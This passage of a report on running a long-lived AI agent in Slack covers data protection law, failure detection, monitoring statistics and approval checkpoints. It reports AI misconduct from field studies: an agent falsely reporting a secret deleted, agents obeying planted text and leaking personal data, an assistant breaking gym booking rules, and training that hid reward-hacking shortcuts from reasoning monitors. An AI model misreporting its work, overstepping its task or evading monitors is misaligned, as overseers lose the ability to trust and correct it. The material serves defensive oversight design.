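In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Aim Security had found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could have used it to bypass the protections that keep one user's files from other users. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

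On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified another Copilot fault, this one involving no attacker. The bug let Copilot Chat summarise drafts and sent emails labelled confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

How serious the bug was depends on what the label was for. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says the bug "led to privacy breaches". Microsoft's statement is more specific, and the entry identifies no one who read another person's email. But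 a company may use the label to keep legal advice or personnel files away from AI, and for about two weeks that control did not work as intended.

An assistant can also expose private material when every control works. Slack promises that its AI features use only what the person asking can already access, and Copilot follows the same principle. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, December 2026) reports that security experts are concerned about how much employees are already allowed to see. A redundancy plan in a badly protected folder may go unnoticed for years until someone asks an assistant about next year's budget and the plan appears in the answer. A company should check who can open its files before it connects an agent to them.

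### What the records contain about people

The transcript is the largest store of private conversation that the agent creates. It holds requests to Claude and, in some channels, messages that Claude reads even though nobody addressed them to it. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* stated that a transcript could also contain attached files, data from connected tools, and the original and edited versions of a message.

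Guests' messages also enter the transcript, and Anthropic holds them as the data of the organisation that uses Claude. In channels that two companies share, Slack applies each company's retention settings to its own members' messages, so a supplier may believe that its messages disappear after 90 days. If Claude has read them, a copy can remain in the customer's transcripts for much longer.

Slack advises developers to keep metadata rather than store Slack data, and to fetch messages again when needed. An agent built that way would leave less private text behind, but an investigator could not see a message that someone deleted after the agent acted on it.

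Claude Tag's administration pages do not show managers what people write to Claude. But on the Enterprise plan, the company can retrieve transcripts once its Primary Owner turns on the Compliance API, as Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains. DMs have transcripts too, so employees shouldn't assume that their employer can't read their one-to-one conversations with Claude.

Illingworth (2026) notes in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft also copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. He adds that no employer has yet been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into such a tool.

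### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to transcripts because they contain information about identifiable people. The deployer is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for it. Anthropic would normally process the data on the deployer's behalf.

The company must choose a specific purpose before it collects the data. If it tells employees that it keeps transcripts to investigate agent failures, it can't simply reuse them to rate how quickly Jordan answers messages. It must also limit itself to the data that the purpose requires. If the mail system's log shows which supplier received the email, nobody needs to open the transcript to find out.

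Consent is rarely a sound legal basis at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Companies more often rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against those of employees. Information about an employee's hospital stay is health data, for which the GDPR requires an additional legal ground. An agent in a private channel will eventually come across such data, even if nobody intended it to.

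When processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must complete a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. EU regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include new technology and data about people who cannot easily object, such as employees. A company that gives a long-running agent access to private channels should therefore expect to need an assessment. It should also review the assessment when the product changes. For example, in August 2026 Claude Tag began to judge for itself when to join a conversation.

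Employees and guests have the right to know that the company holds their data, and can generally ask for a copy. A contractor who has never spoken to Claude could ask for one if Claude has read her messages. The company may find it hard to answer because Anthropic leaves Claude Tag transcripts out of its ordinary data exports. Deleting the data is even harder because no setting deletes a single thread's transcript.

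Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board published an expert report by Isabel Barberá on privacy risks in language models, which also covers agents and includes a worked example of an assistant that manages travel and schedules. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and stressed that they remain responsible for complying with data protection law. Spain's data protection agency issued guidance in February and gave particular attention to what agents remember.

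The British warning fits Claude Tag closely. Many companies want the agent to "help the team with its work", but that purpose sets almost no limit on what Claude may read or how long it should remember what it reads.

### The Bărbulescu test for reading messages

The leading European judgment on monitoring employees' messages concerns a much simpler technology than AI agents. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week, found private conversations with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes.

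In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, on 5 September 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It accepted that employers may monitor communications, but held that their instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. It told national courts to examine six points, which a company can apply to an agent's transcripts:

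- **Notice.** Did the employer tell employees in advance that it might monitor their messages, and how? A general IT policy from before the agent arrived probably does not mention transcripts.
- **Extent.** Did it record only the flow of messages or also their content, for how long, and who could see the results? Claude Tag stores content by default.
- **Reasons.** Did it have legitimate grounds? Reading content needs a weightier justification than recording who wrote to whom.
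- **Alternatives.** Could it have achieved the same aim less intrusively, for instance from the logs of connected systems?
- **Consequences.** What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results for the purpose it had announced?
- **Safeguards.** Could the employer read the content before it had warned the employee that this might happen?

The judgment binds states, not companies, but courts in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe have to take it into account when an employee sues. The case concerned an employer who monitored one employee, whereas an agent's transcripts cover everyone in the channel, and the company creates them before it suspects anyone. However, a stored transcript that nobody opens intrudes less than one that a manager reads, so the degree of intrusion depends largely on who can open the transcript and when.

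### Germany and the United States

In Germany, a company with a works council (the elected body that represents its employees) usually cannot introduce such an agent on its own. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that the rule covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Claude Tag's transcripts can identify the sender of each message, so the rule very probably applies. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

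In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that had objected to an employer letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts. The council lost largely because the employer had no access to what staff typed. The records that make a workplace agent auditable give the employer that access, so they also give the works council a say.

In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-65/23 that a works agreement on employee data must comply with the GDPR's general principles, including necessity. So an employer and works council could not make it lawful for every manager to read every transcript just by agreeing to it.

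US law is much more permissive. Federal law generally allows a private employer to read messages on systems it provides for work, especially if employees have accepted a policy that says so. Some states add duties. Since May 2022, for example, New York has required employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies rights over their personal data. Federal labour law also limits spying on employees who are organising a union.

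A company with offices in Munich and Chicago could apply a different rule in each, but a shared channel may contain messages from employees in both, who have very different rights. Applying the stricter rule to the whole channel is simpler than separating the messages.

### When a lawsuit reaches the transcript

A company may have to hand over its transcripts even if it never reads them. In US civil cases, each side can make proportionate demands for relevant documents that the other possesses or controls. An Enterprise customer can retrieve its Claude Tag transcripts at any time, so a court would probably treat them as under the customer's control, even though Anthropic stores them. Anthropic lists legal discovery among the uses of the retrieval interface.

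If the supplier sues over the misdirected email, its lawyers could ask for the transcript of the session that produced it. They might read messages that employees had deleted from Slack and remarks about the supplier that nobody expected it to see. The company can ask the court to limit the request or to keep Jordan's medical details confidential, but it can't destroy the transcript.

A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Automatic deletion in Claude Tag applies to the whole organisation, so the company would have to export the relevant transcripts before they are deleted or stop deletion for everyone. Courts can also override a provider's normal deletion. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's general duty to keep these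 conversations ended that September and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

Legal privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. An agent can endanger that protection by sharing the advice too widely. If Claude summarises a lawyer's opinion in a channel that includes a contractor, the other side in a dispute may argue that the company has given up confidentiality. The same argument could arise if the opinion remains in the notes of a private channel that later becomes public.

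Courts are only starting to decide how privilege applies to conversations with AI. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not protect documents a defendant had prepared with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the defendant had used it without his lawyers' direction, and that the consumer terms gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. A company's lawyer who uses Claude under a business contract is in a better position on the last two points, but the ruling doesn't settle whether privilege would apply. Until courts do, a company has good reason to keep agents out of the channels where it discusses legal disputes.

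### How much of the record to open

Organizations can reduce the conflict by holding fewer private conversations that include agents. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, recommends using public channels by default and private ones only for a specific reason. Agents can learn only from what they see, and the article calls a private channel "a blind spot for every agent that reports on it". Working in public also gives more colleagues a chance to notice mistakes without anyone having to open a transcript.

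This advice works for a bug report or a launch checklist, but not for Jordan's hospital stay, a dismissal or an unannounced merger, which have to remain private. DeLanghe herself observes that people often move to DMs because they dislike showing half-finished work, and an agent that reads and remembers everything may add to that discomfort. Both companies also benefit commercially when agents see more. GDPR duties also apply in public channels, where Jordan's messages are still his personal data.

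A company can instead record what the agent does but not what people write. Anthropic already keeps prompts and answers out of its audit logs. Access to transcripts requires a separate permission, so a company could give its monitoring software a key without that permission. This approach fits the distinction in *Bărbulescu* between the flow of messages and their content.

In the supplier case, the company would know that Claude sent the email, but not whether it had misread a contract or followed an instruction hidden in one, so it would not know how to prevent a repeat. Metadata can also be revealing, since a reader could infer a good deal from a late-night session in a channel called "redundancies-march". With Claude Tag, Anthropic would still store the transcripts, so the company would be choosing not to read them, and a court could still demand them.

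The remaining option is to keep the content but seal it. The company decides in advance which events justify opening a transcript, such as a complaint, a security alert or a court order. The investigator writes down what she needs and why, and a second person, such as the data protection officer, has to agree. She then sees only the relevant session, the system records that she opened it, and the company tells the people concerned as soon as telling them can't harm the investigation.

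Some products support parts of this. According to Speakeasy's *Observability / Agent Sessions*, even administrators need a separate permission to read other people's transcripts in its monitoring tool, which also covers Claude Tag, and the tool logs each time someone opens one. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a key for a single channel or a second approval, so a company using Claude Tag would have to give the key to a custodian, who would find the right session and pass on only that.

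For private channels, this is the easiest of the three approaches to defend under European law, and it keeps the evidence an investigation needs. It also delays the investigator, which matters if the agent is still sending emails while the investigator waits for a signature. An emergency rule could let one person open a transcript immediately and justify it the next day, as long as someone checks the justification.

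A more serious problem with sealing is that transcripts are opened only when something triggers a review. Software can scan them for card numbers or passwords without a person reading them, but employees have to know about the scanning too, and it finds only what someone has programmed it to detect. If Claude misreads a currency and copies the wrong figure into forty documents, nothing flags the error and nobody complains, so the transcript that would explain it stays sealed.

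## Detecting failure when nobody is watching

A company that keeps its transcripts sealed needs another way to find out that an agent has gone wrong. No colleague is watching Jordan's private channel at three in the morning, so the company depends on checks set up beforehand. Those checks largely determine how long a failure goes undetected.

Six kinds of failure matter most for long-running work, and each leaves a different sign.

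| Failure | What people may see | Check that would find it | Does the check need private messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent stalling | No reply, or a status that never changes | A timer outside the agent that alerts someone if no result arrives | No |
| False report of completion | A confident "done" | Comparing the report with the connected system | Only the agent's report |
| Drift from the instruction | Steady work on something else | Comparing the current plan with the request at set times | Yes |
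| Wrong note reused from memory | The same mistake in new work | Reviewing each note with its source and date | Yes, or at least the notes |
| Action beyond the request | Often nothing, until an outsider complains | Alerts on changes that the task did not need | Usually not |
| Obeying text planted by an outsider | An action that nobody in the thread asked for | Tracing each outside action to a person with authority | Yes |

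A company can look for stalled work, false reports and excessive actions without reading private conversations, because most of the evidence is in its own systems. The other three kinds of failure are harder to detect because a person or a program has to compare what the agent did with what people wrote.

### Two field studies

Much of the public evidence about such failures comes from two experiments in which agents worked for weeks among people who used chat and email.

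*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from a two-week study of six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software that also appears in Singapore's guidance, and had lasting memory, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat program similar to Slack. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

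In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff, who dealt with the agent over Slack. The shop lost money in the first phase. For the second, the companies used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added another agent, Seymour Cash, to manage it.

A company can't use either experiment to estimate how often Claude will fail in the launch channel. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, not how often they do, and they gave their agents far more freedom than a careful administrator would. Vendors have since replaced most of these models. But both studies describe how each failure looked at the time and, in several cases, who noticed it.

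### Stalled work and endless work

When an agent stalls, the only sign may be that nothing happens. Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often failed to start because of software bugs, and that a person usually had to notice and restart them. OpenClaw also wakes each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the software hides the agent's reply, so the owner can't tell a the healthy agent from one whose check-in has failed.

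The model's provider can also interrupt the work. Quinn, an agent that used Kimi K2.5, kept stopping mid-answer on politically sensitive subjects, such as the sentencing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai. The only explanation was "An unknown error occurred". If a company's morning news summary failed like this, its staff might not connect the failure with the subject of an article.

A timer can catch a stall, but it has to run outside the agent, because a stopped agent can't be relied on to report that it has stopped. If Jordan's nine o'clock summary hasn't appeared by 9:15, a separate program could alert the routine's current owner, not just its creator.

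An agent can also stay active without making progress. In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure use. That is fewer than 7,000 a day, so an alarm for unusual spending probably wouldn't have gone off. A timer triggered only by inactivity wouldn't have gone off either. Monitoring has to check for a result, such as a finished document, and the task needs an end date.

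People can also misjudge activity in the other direction. The researchers designed this test after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

### False reports of completion

Ash also gave the study's clearest false report. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a secret and asked it to delete the message, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had removed only the local setup, so Ash had lost access to its mail without deleting the secret.

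The owner found the error because he looked at the system that held the message. Checking Ash's own email program would have found no message and seemed to confirm the report. If Claude reports that it has updated forty documents in the company's online drive, a short program can check the drive for how many documents Claude's account changed that day. This shows whether the changes exist, but not whether they are correct.

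Because the study gives no rate for false reports, a company has to measure its own. If it checks the reports from 100 randomly chosen completed tasks against the connected system and finds no false ones, it can be fairly confident that its true rate is below 3%. At a rate of 3%, a sample of that size would contain no false reports only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). At a rate just under 3%, a team that receives 50 reports a week would still get one or two false ones in most weeks.

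### Drift and wrong notes

An agent that drifts starts with a real request and moves away from it in small steps. The exchange between Ash and Flux started with a question about how agents coordinate. By the end, they had designed a coordination protocol and written instructions for using it, though nobody had asked for either. In Project Vend, staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its manager had been chatting all night, and that a discussion of business strategy had turned into messages about "eternal transcendence".

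The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts on them. In the launch channel, the baseline would be Jordan's question about what is still open. But Sam's later request for vendor quotes was a legitimate change, and a check against only the first message would flag it as drift. The thread's owner could solve this by restating the task in one message each day, so that a reviewer has a current baseline to compare with the agent's plan.

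Wrong notes are hard to spot because the agent treats them as facts. OpenClaw shows the model its operating instructions at every turn, and the agent can edit those instructions, so one mistaken edit can affect everything it does afterwards. In Claude Tag, a wrong note might show up when Claude gives an old delivery date in a new thread after someone corrected the date in an earlier one.

Correcting the note may not stop Claude from using the old date. When a researcher demanded that Ash forget certain people, Ash removed their names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone. But the running session still contained the whole conversation, and a second researcher noticed the contradiction when Ash revealed that it still knew one of the names. After correcting a note in Claude Tag, a team should continue in a new thread and check there which date Claude uses. Even then, Claude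 can look up past sessions in the channel and may find the old date again.

### Actions beyond the request

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant that had been asked to book gym classes made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Directorate connects the case with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

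The user got the classes, so the result alone would have looked like a success. The harm fell on another customer, who had no access to the agent or its records. To detect such a failure, a company has to check everything the agent changed. The task required only a new booking in the user's name, so an alert on changes to other people's records would have revealed the problem within minutes, though the other customer would already have lost their place.

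Agents can also leave programs running. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, it started two background programs with no end point and said the setup was complete. When the researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running. An administrator who reviewed a list of new scheduled jobs and background programs each week would find such programs.

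### Instructions from outsiders

The earlier cases of Slack's assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that planted text can influence what an assistant does. IMDA describes another test, which Google ran with Singapore government agencies, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent's job was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots. The testers considered a case where an attacker builds a chatbot whose answers contain harmful instructions. In some runs, the agent followed instructions in the text to visit web addresses.

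An agent can leak private data in response to an open request. Shapira and colleagues placed invented personal details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. When someone other than its owner asked for the social security number contained in an email, Jarvis refused. But when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included. A filter that looks for suspicious requests might have caught the first wording but not the second.

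A better check is for a reviewer or a program to trace each message that Claude sends outside the company back to the instruction behind it, then determine whether the instruction's author had the authority to give it. If the only source is a sentence in a supplier's contract, Claude has probably obeyed planted text. A company can also send an alert when the agent contacts an unfamiliar address, although Claude Tag's record of network events is incomplete.

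### How small error rates add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. Suppose Claude gets 99.9% of its steps right, an error rate of 0.1%, and a task lasting several days takes 2,000 steps. The chance of at least one error is:

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

The task therefore has an 86% chance of containing at least one mistake, and will contain two on average. To bring that chance below 5%, Claude could make no more than about one mistake in 39,000 steps.

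This calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that the steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Agents often notice a failed command and try again, which lowers the risk of a lasting error. Errors also tend to cluster, as when an agent misreads a currency and repeats the mistake in one document after another. At the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free run more likely, but the runs that do have errors contain more of them.

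Many of the mistakes will be harmless, such as a search in the wrong folder. A company needs to stop serious mistakes from spreading to later documents more than it needs to prevent every mistake. It can do this by checking intermediate results, for instance by having someone confirm the main figures before Claude copies them anywhere.

### What people miss when they read a sample

People tend to supervise less as an agent improves. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, where the longest stretches of work without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupted it more often. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025,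 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study.

Fewer interventions may mean that the agent needed less help or that people paid less attention, and these averages can't distinguish between the two. Users also have to be present to interrupt. With a long-running agent in a chat channel, people more often review a sample of the work afterwards.

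Suppose a reviewer reads a random 5% of all sessions, and the same fault is present in ten of them. Each faulty session has a 95% chance of escaping her, so the chance that she reads at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If each session has an independent 5% chance of being selected for review, a reviewer who always recognises a fault when she sees it will still miss one that appears in ten sessions 60% of the time. If she recognises it only half the time, her chance of finding it falls from 40% to 22%. Even with perfect recognition, the fault would have to appear in 59 sessions for her to have a 95% chance of finding it.

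Reading randomly chosen sessions works reasonably well for finding faults that recur often, and it gives the company an unbiased estimate of how common they are. But it is a poor way to find a single serious mistake. For that, the company should choose sessions by what Claude did, for example by reading every session in which it emailed an outsider or changed a payment. A small random sample of the rest would still be useful, because the company's list of dangerous actions may be incomplete.

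### Why most alarms are false

Software can check every action instead of a sample, but when bad actions are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose Claude takes 10,000 actions, of which five are bad. A monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average, it raises these alarms:

- **Correct alarms:** 95% of 5, or 4.75.
- **False alarms:** 1% of 9,995, or about 100.

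The share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{4.75}{4.75 + 99.95} \approx 0.045$$

So fewer than 5% of the alarms are right, even though the monitor sounds accurate. The calculation assumes that both rates hold for every kind of action and that someone has correctly labelled the actions as good or bad. If the monitor's misses are independent, it also has a 23% chance of overlooking at least one of the five bad actions.

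The monitor is still useful because a reviewer can check about 105 actions instead of 10,000. But after twenty false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer may start dismissing alarms without looking, which is another form of automation bias. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 good actions.

A company can increase the share of alarms that are correct by monitoring fewer kinds of actions. Suppose most of the 10,000 actions are searches, only 200 change data or contact outsiders, and all five bad actions are among those 200. If the same monitor checked only the 200, it would produce about two false alarms, and more than two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. But it would miss any harm that begins with a search.

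### Monitoring by a second model

The company could also have a second model check the alarms before a person sees them. If this model were as accurate as the first monitor and made its mistakes independently, about 82% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the two together would catch 90% of the bad actions instead of 95%.

Project Vend suggests that two models may not be independent. Anthropic introduced a manager, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving away money. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for generous treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic observed that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect from the same underlying model. Asking a second model adds little if it makes the same mistake about a customer's story as the first.

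The results also show that a supervisor can improve one number without solving the problem. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop all the income from a sale. A company that tracked only discounts would have concluded that the supervision was effective.

In another case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a second employee pointed out that US law had banned such contracts since 1958. The second employee could object because the discussion was visible in Slack, and the agents might have signed if it had taken place in a one-to-one DM.

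Models from the same family sometimes catch each other's errors. Flux once mistook its own Discord messages for a twin's and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash, which used the same model, correctly worked out what had happened but didn't intervene or pass on its diagnosis, and Flux took about six minutes to recover. A monitoring agent needs a clear instruction to report problems and a direct way to alert a responsible person.

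These cases support using a monitor model from a different provider than the agent's model, and giving it the connected systems' logs as well as the agent's summary. The two models may still share errors, since developers train them on much of the same text. Before relying on a monitor, the company using the agent should test it on that agent's known failures. Sending a private channel to a second provider also creates another copy of the conversation, which the company would have to cover in its data protection assessment.

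Simple rules may work better for some problems. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes in Project Vend was making Claudius follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. For Claude in the launch channel, a program that compares every supplier address with an approved list would be more reliable than asking another model whether the email looks right.

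### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this text can sometimes learn why an agent made a mistake. In the tests that Google ran with Singapore's agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. The agent's reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had. According to IMDA, knowing this allowed the developers to write more specific instructions.

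Such a monitor works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can weaken that habit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a good score without properly doing the task, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

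Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

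A perfect reader of the reasoning could have found about 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run, but only 64% by the end. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't apply directly to Claude or even to Gemini. But they show that a company can't be sure an agent did the work properly just because its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Google uses the result to illustrate why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

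Suspicious reasoning is still worth investigating, since even the damaged model openly mentioned most of its shortcuts. Only Anthropic could check Claude Tag's reasoning, because the transcripts available to customers omit it. A company choosing an agent should ask whether the vendor monitors the agent's reasoning, whether training penalises what the model writes there, and whether the vendor will tell customers what it finds.

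### What the frameworks ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring agents continuously, with software that compares an agent's behaviour with rules or with its normal pattern and raises an alert or pauses the agent when something is unusual. The software should also flag differences between what the agent says it will do and what it does. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

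IMDA is more specific about alerts, and suggests triggering one when an agent tries to open something without permission or repeats the same kind of tool call too often within a set period. It also recommends checking for statistical anomalies and having agents watch other agents. The company should decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one may require stopping the agent until a person has looked into it.

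The IMDA, NIST and ISO/IEC frameworks set no limit on how long a company can take to detect a failure. IMDA wants serious anomalies to surface "as early as possible". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring systems in use, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to decide what to monitor and when.

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but they start too late to help detect failures. For high-risk systems, it requires deployers to monitor operation and providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider generally has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. If a failure goes unnoticed for six weeks, the reporting period doesn't start until after that. An email to the wrong supplier would probably not count as a serious incident anyway.

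This lets a company claim that it monitors an agent continuously even if nobody reads weekend alerts until Monday. To find out whether the monitoring works, a customer or auditor should ask for the longest acceptable delay for each kind of failure and the delays the company has measured.

### Setting a detection time

The delay before someone can act on a failure includes the wait for the next check, the time needed to recognise the fault, and the time needed to reach that person. If a check runs every $T$ hours and failures begin at random moments, the wait for the next check averages $T/2$ and can be as long as $T$. A daily check therefore adds 12 hours on average. If it runs only at nine on weekday mornings, a failure at five on Friday afternoon goes unnoticed for at least 64 hours.

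Reviewing only a sample of sessions delays detection. If an agent starts making the same mistake in every session and a reviewer reads 5% of sessions, she will reach the first faulty one after 20 sessions on average. At one session a day, that is almost three weeks. If the mistake is easy to miss, detection takes even longer.

How quickly a failure must be detected depends on how quickly the damage grows. If Claude has misread a currency and produces ten documents a day, a daily check limits the damage to about ten documents. A stalled checklist can usually wait until morning, unless the launch is that day. An email to the wrong supplier does harm as soon as Claude sends it, so detection comes too late and the company needs an approval step beforehand.

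For the launch channel, a reasonable first set of targets might be:

| Failure | Target | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled summary does not appear | 15 minutes after it is due, in working hours | The routine's current owner |
| Claude reports work that the connected system does not show | One hour | The thread's owner |
| Claude changes a record outside the task | Five minutes, at any hour | The person on call |
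| The work no longer matches the request | One working day | The thread's owner |
| A saved note is wrong | One week, or before anyone relies on it for an outside message | The channel's owner |
| Claude acts on an outsider's instruction | Five minutes, at any hour | The security team |

These times are only a starting point. A five-minute target at night requires someone on call, and few teams would pay for that to protect a checklist. A company that can't staff the night should reduce what the agent may do then.

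The company can then test its targets by deliberately causing harmless failures, much as Datadog tested Microsoft's logs. An administrator could pause a routine in a test channel, ask Claude to save a file to a folder it can't write to, or add a false delivery date to Claude's notes. She records when each failure began and when the right person learned of it. If she pauses the routine on Friday morning and nobody reacts until Tuesday morning, the detection delay for stalled work is four days rather than 15 minutes.

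## Approving, stopping and undoing the agent's work

When a mistake would be noticed too late, as with an email to the wrong supplier, a company can make the agent wait for a person's approval. The company also needs ways to stop the agent and repair its work, because people sometimes approve bad requests.

### Where to place checkpoints

An action may need approval depending on whether the company can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do and who would be affected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. If Claude has misread a contract, it may also misjudge whether an email based on that contract needs approval.

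IMDA also suggests a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

Decisions about which work needs approval can overlook the people that work affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code write all his code without asking for approval but checks each review it does of other people's code on his behalf. Kai can fix a mistake in his own code, but a colleague may act on a bad review before Kai notices the problem.

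For the launch channel, the rules might be:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who is affected | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the checklist | Yes, in seconds | The team | No approval |
| Copy a price into forty documents | Yes, with some work | Several departments | Approve the price once, before copying |
| Email a supplier | No | An outsider | Approve the text and the recipient |
| Pay a deposit | Rarely | The company and an outsider | Approve with a written reason |

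*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action alone may not give a reviewer enough information to judge it. Suppose Claude asks to post a delivery date in a public channel. The post looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the date comes from a confidential contract, so the request should name the date's source. The request should also fix the exact text and recipient, because an agent can carry out a different action from the one the person approved.

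IMDA recommends short approval requests that state the risk, without long logs. Its example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. Its permission to edit files lasts for one session, and a command already allowed can need fresh approval if a later version looks riskier.

### When the approver is away

Someone who works from nine to five on weekdays is available for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Four nights leave gaps of 16 hours, and the weekend leaves one of 64. A request that arrives at a random moment in a gap waits for half the gap on average, so the average wait over the whole week is:

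$$\frac{4 \times \frac{16^2}{2} + \frac{64^2}{2}}{168} \approx 15 \text{ hours}$$

This assumes that the approver answers immediately when at work. A task with three such checkpoints in a row could wait almost two days.

IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the approver is unreachable. If the agent could proceed when nobody answers, the checkpoint would provide no protection at night. The agent can often continue with the rest of the task after a denial. Claude could save the supplier email as a draft and return to the checklist, as long as it doesn't treat the email as sent in later steps.

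A person can also approve work in advance, within limits. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the credential. Similarly, on Friday afternoon Jordan could approve sending one email to each of three named suppliers, with the approval expiring on Monday morning, but the mail system would have to enforce those limits.

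### The load on one person

Suppose a company runs 30 agents, each makes eight approval requests a day, and a careful review takes two minutes:

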